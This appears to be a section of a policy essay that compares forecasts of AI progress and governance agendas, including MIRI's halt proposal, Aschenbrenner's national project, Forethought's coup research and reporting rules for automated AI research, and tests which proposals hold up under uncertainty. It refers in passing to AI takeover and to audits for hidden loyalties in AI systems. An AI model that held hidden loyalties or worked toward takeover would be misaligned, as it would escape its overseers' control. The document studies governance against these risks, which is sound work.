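Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but that does not show how often they use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 12% figure is so far from 76% that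 the two surveys must have measured different things.

The share of working hours spent using AI is more informative than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%. These figures imply that an hour of use saved about 15 minutes. If people used AI for a fifth of all working hours and saved time at the same rate, productivity would rise by about 5%. That would be a large gain for any economy, but far short of explosive growth. This calculation would not hold if AI could do whole jobs without a person.

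Use has grown greatly since then, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. The economic effects are still modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come mostly from spending on AI rather than using it, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, also found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but disagrees with them about the risks.

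These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because people who expect one expect the economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it. If an explosion began inside a few companies, GDP statistics would be among the last indicators to reflect it.

### What would change each side's mind

Members of both camps wrote a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk* magazine. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy it by then, their view will have failed or stopped being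 useful.

The three AI Futures Project members who signed the statement thought AI companies would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within ten years. But Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

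High benchmark scores cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Meta now offer personal agents to the public, but people can still disagree about whether these work well enough to meet his condition.

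A clearer test is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams using simple tools. By summer 2026, AI had roughly caught up with professional forecasters. That doesn't contradict the prediction, but AI's performance soon will if it keeps improving at the same rate.

The joint statement contains no comparable test for the AI Futures Project, but the project's three members had already moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events since April 2025. Their theory also implies a test. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so they would have to give up their central claim if that automation happened and progress hardly sped up.

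Both sides want to develop measurements that could show early which future is coming. The most useful ones would come from inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, they agree with the AI Futures Project that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

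## How the agendas differ and which research survives if the premise is wrong

Better measurements may eventually show whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but researchers and funders have to choose projects before then. Their choice depends on more than the explosion itself, because each agenda combines it with other assumptions:

| Agenda | Timelines | Takeoff | Alignment | Leading projects | Role of the state | Central question | What it leaves out |
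|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | This century | Probably fast (Bostrom); uncertain (Dafoe) | Hard and unsolved | One may dominate | Joins bodies that prevent a race | Who gains a decisive lead, and how can rivals avoid racing? | An order of priorities |
| Forethought's grand challenges | Research mostly automated in 2–8 years | A century of progress in a decade | May succeed | Preferably several | Makes laws and treaties early | What else has to go right? | How to stop development |
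| Forethought's coup research | Plausibly 5–10 years | Fast is worse, but not essential | Dangerous either way | Few, with narrowing access | Both threat and safeguard | How can society stop a few people from seizing power? | Takeover by AI itself |
| MIRI | Possibly before 2030 | Under ten years | Too hard to solve in time | Any one could be fatal | The United States and China lead a treaty | How can governments stop development? | Most decisions about life after a halt |
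| ControlAI | Near enough to legislate now | Hard to predict | Needs a new science first | None should build superintelligence | Passes bans, then a treaty | How can governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years? | A test for ending the ban |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | About a year without a deal | Solvable with time and AI's help | Dozens | Enforces a shared limit | How can governments stretch takeoff over a decade? | A way to settle disputes |
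| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence by 2030 | About a year | Manageable with a lead | One American project | Runs the project | How can the United States win safely? | China's response before the project finishes |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation possible within a few years | Uncertain | Unsolved | Several companies | Collects data and prepares | How can governments detect and steer an explosion? | Explosions driven by better chips |
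| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for economic change | Gradual | An engineering problem | Many | Builds resilience | How can institutions adapt? | Military AI |

These agendas differ less in when they expect advanced AI than in their other assumptions. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, even people who are fairly sceptical of existential risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. MIRI and Aschenbrenner both think very dangerous AI could arrive by 2030, but MIRI wants to stop it and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build it first. They disagree mainly because Aschenbrenner, unlike MIRI, expects a project with a comfortable lead to make its AI safe.

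### Removing one assumption at a time

If one assumption is false and the others hold, some questions lose their point and others need a different answer:

| Assumption removed | Questions that lose their point | Questions that change | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | How to influence the people now in charge of AI | Which countries and companies to study | How to verify a treaty |
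| Fast takeoff | How to respond when a lead of months becomes decisive | How to prevent coups, which now means watching for slow erosion of democracy | Who commands automated armies |
| Hard alignment | How to sustain a halt for decades | How to prevent a race, which now looks safer to the racers | Coups, weapons, space and digital minds |
| Few leading projects | How to keep one company from having the only powerful AI | How to enforce a treaty on many developers | How to defend against attacks |
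| An active state | How to run a national project or negotiate a treaty | Who audits companies and under what contracts | How to detect hidden loyalties |

Longer timelines would change which actors matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely does so. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely to lead as the United States. A promise from OpenAI's current managers would be worth little by then, but a method for inspecting data centres would still work, whoever owned them.

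Taylor's estimates suggest that research on coups would keep its importance in the later scenarios, but research only on American companies would not. Assuming no AI takeover, she puts the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all resources at 24% in the 2027 scenario, 20% in the 2035 one and 25% in the 2045 one. The source of the danger changes more, because Chinese dominance becomes more likely between the earliest and latest scenarios, and the risk of a coup in the United States, if it dominates, falls from 22% to 7%. Taylor and MacAskill call many of their numbers guesses, and say that making the estimates on another day could have changed which timeline looked best.

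Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on a takeoff of months, but MIRI's case for a halt doesn't. The value of r therefore matters more to his agenda than to MIRI's.

Solving alignment would remove MIRI's main reason for a halt, but it would also make racing more attractive to governments that believed it was safe.

Several assumptions may fail together. If the software loop doesn't cause an explosion soon, a later one would depend more on chips and factories, and would probably be slower. Anyone who gives up short timelines should therefore also be less confident of a fast takeoff.

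### The case for betting on fast scenarios

A researcher can reasonably focus on fast scenarios while thinking slow ones more likely. If AI automates AI research in 2028, governance work that starts in 2030 will be too late, whereas much of the work for an explosion in 2045 can wait. Fast scenarios are also more neglected, because slow ones give governments and donors many years to notice the problem and help.

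Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, which credits much of this reasoning to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, adds that work on a fast scenario can be more precise because researchers already know which companies, techniques and politicians would probably be involved. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that people who prepare for an early explosion can change their plans if it doesn't come, but people who prepare for a late one cannot recover the lost time if it comes early.

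Multiplier gives the example of a person who can start policy work in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Greenblatt assigns 15% of the importance of decisions about AI to the years before 2029, 45% to the years between 2029 and 2036, and 40% to later years. In a rough version of the calculation, the degree is worthwhile because the student misses 15 points but gains 18 (40% of 45).

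Multiplier then triples the weight of the years before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The shares become 44%, 43% and 13%. The student now misses 44 points and gains only 17. The answer depends on these weights, which Multiplier acknowledges may be "totally wrong".

### The case against

Neglected work has little value if it is also hopeless. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.1, whatever those odds are. If the chance of a good outcome is 50%, the project raises it by 2.4 percentage points. The gain is 0.2 points if the chance is 2%, and about 0.4 points if it is 95%.

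This is why people with opposite views of the danger can both have reasons to specialise. If a fast world and a slow one are equally likely, someone who gives the fast one a 50% chance of going well and the slow one 95% should focus on the fast one, while someone who puts those chances at 2% and 50% should focus on the slow one. Delaney calls the second strategy "playing to your outs". On balance, he finds the arguments for short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests planning for an explosion earlier than the median forecast.

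Institutions also take time to build. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. If automation made such a project useless, it would keep about half its expected value, and it would still be a better choice than a quick project if its payoff, when it arrived in time, were more than twice as large. Ord's examples of slow projects include the field of AI governance, which Dafoe was only beginning to establish when they met ten years earlier.

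Long before the current forecasts, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see distant dangers too poorly to choose the right specialised work. Specialised work done early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. He preferred early work that sets a better direction, builds skills or recruits more people, because its benefits accumulate. He also accepted an early start for research whose steps must be done in sequence.

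That essay assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years later, researchers can study the companies and systems involved, so the argument for delaying specialised work is much weaker. The argument that some steps must be done in sequence still favours starting early on treaties and inspection equipment.

Some unfinished work could also be useful if an intelligence explosion is rapid. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that an incomplete research agenda could direct a later AI towards the right problem. This is a good reason to write down important questions and partial answers. The argument applies less to a treaty organisation, which needs members and inspectors as well as a research agenda.

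Failed forecasts also damage credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss concern about AI when 2027 passes without an explosion, because many took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustration. The loss of credibility would do the most harm if AI progress is slow, because researchers would still need officials to listen to them. Giving a range of dates instead of a single date is more honest and reduces this risk.

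Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a century away. These forecasts concern different events, but together they leave plenty of room for both fast and slow scenarios.

Taylor and MacAskill recommend focusing on different AI timelines depending on the type of work and whether people contribute labour or money. They favour short timelines for people who can start reducing the risk of AI takeover immediately, and timelines closer to 2035 for people who fund that work. For research that improves the future if AI does not take over, including research on coups, they tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years. MacAskill's agenda may therefore be more valuable in slow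 scenarios than its emphasis on urgency suggests.

Different people can prepare for different AGI arrival dates. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and wants specialists across a portfolio. Someone already advising an AI company should usually keep doing it, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution should not give it up because AGI might arrive first. The case for betting on fast scenarios is a good reason to give them extra weight, but a poor reason for everyone to focus on them.

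### A worked example

The following values are invented. A plan for a halt is worth 10 in a fast world and 1 in a slow one. A rule that makes companies report on automated research is worth 6 in a fast world and 5 in a slow one. If the chance of the fast world is 30%, their expected values are:

Halt plan: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

Reporting rule: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3

If p is the probability of the fast world, the expected value of the halt plan is 1 + 9p and that of the reporting rule is 5 + p. These are equal at p = 0.5, so the halt plan is better only if the fast world is more likely than not.

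The result assumes that the value of 10 already accounts for the chance of failure. If a successful halt is worth 10 but there is only a 40% chance that governments would agree to it, the plan is worth 4 in the fast world. It would then be worth less than the reporting rule even if an explosion were certain. The calculation depends heavily on its inputs, and MIRI could reply that preventing extinction deserves a value far above 10.

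It also leaves out option value, the benefit of being able to choose after learning more. Suppose diplomats prepare a halt plan in advance, and the reports show whether the world is the fast or the slow one in time to use it. Governments would then get 10 in the fast world and 5 in the slow one, for an expected value of 6.5. Preparing the plan would therefore add up to 1.2 to the value of the reporting rule alone. If the reports gave enough warning only half the time, preparation would add up to 0.6.

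Misdirected policy can do harm as well as waste effort. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that premature rules can favour large companies, hinder openly available models and block defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the discoveries that such rules prevent. If the damage from a halt made it worth −3 in the slow world, its expected value at a 30% chance of the fast world would fall to 0.9, and it would beat the reporting rule only if that chance were above two-thirds.

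Adding up the value of projects one by one also ignores the risk that they fail together. If five projects each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. If the same election decides whether all five fail, that chance is 50%. A funder who chose the five projects with the highest expected values could end up with five that depend on the same event.

### Tests for a robust project

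Each of these omissions suggests a quality to look for in a project. The project should be useful early, since nobody knows how much time is left. Its most expensive parts should wait for observable indicators, which preserves option value. Governments should be able to reverse it if it does harm. It should also not depend on a single political outcome, because many other projects may depend on the same outcome.

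Other researchers give similar advice without agreeing on a forecast. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that governments facing deep uncertainty may become deadlocked over assumptions or adopt a plan that fails if its assumptions are wrong. It recommends Robust Decision Making, a method in which analysts test a policy against many possible futures to find where it fails. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes the Institute for Law & AI's proposal for "radical optionality", under which governments would invest now in tools they might need in a crisis.

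Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) apply comparable criteria to 23 measures in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want policies that have benefits even if the risks prove unlikely, don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage and don't create powers that officials would probably misuse. But seven of the measures aim to extend the American lead in AI, for instance through tighter chip controls. Those are safe choices only for someone who already thinks a larger American lead reduces the danger.

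Fist and colleagues also show how an indicator could determine when an expensive policy takes effect. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety research or to new applications. Companies would pay little of the cost if automated research never crossed the threshold.

Choosing the indicator is difficult. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans for slow scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half that threshold, but other companies may count differently. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly capability test scores, may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

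Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to prompt a review rather than an automatic response, because people argue about what a threshold means even after AI has crossed it. But a review may be too slow if progress takes weeks. One compromise is a restriction that starts automatically but expires after 90 days unless legislators renew it.

Political change is likely before transformative AI arrives, even on quite short timelines. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies only a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term. It is therefore risky for a project to depend on the current president's support, even if Kokotajlo's forecast is right.

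The tests give different results for proposals from four agendas:

| Proposal | Useful early | Observable indicator | Reversible | Independent of one political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automated research (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | Supplies the indicators | Yes | Mostly, since several governments can require them |
| Audits for hidden loyalties before governments buy AI (Forethought) | Yes, if auditors can find them | Yes, each purchase | Yes, perhaps too easily | Partly, since a government must accept checks on itself |
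| A treaty ban on training above 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | Mainly if danger is near | Computing power is measurable, but the ban starts at once | Partly, though lost years of progress are not | No, it needs Washington and Beijing |
| A merger of companies into a state project (Aschenbrenner) | Partly, for security | No agreed one | Hardly, once staff and secrets have moved | No, it needs a competent and trustworthy American government |

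Reversibility can undermine the audit proposal. If the president has the power to cancel the audits, a president planning a coup could use it. Legislators should be able to repeal a safeguard through the ordinary process, but the person it restrains should not be able to remove it alone.

Reporting requirements are the strongest option because they are useful whether or not a rapid intelligence explosion happens, and they supply indicators for other policies. They still have to produce data that officials can understand and use. If companies report only scores on easy tests, the requirements will create paperwork but provide no warning.

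MIRI's proposal does badly on these tests, but the tests measure how much a project depends on particular assumptions, not how much it could achieve. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can reasonably accept a plan that needs two governments and has major downsides. They may also expect any clear warning to come too late, which would make waiting for an indicator a serious mistake.

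Governments could meanwhile begin the parts of the treaty that require less agreement. Fist and colleagues propose building hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, which would show what inspectors can and cannot detect. Engineers could start this work before the next election or forecast, and it would not commit anyone to a halt.
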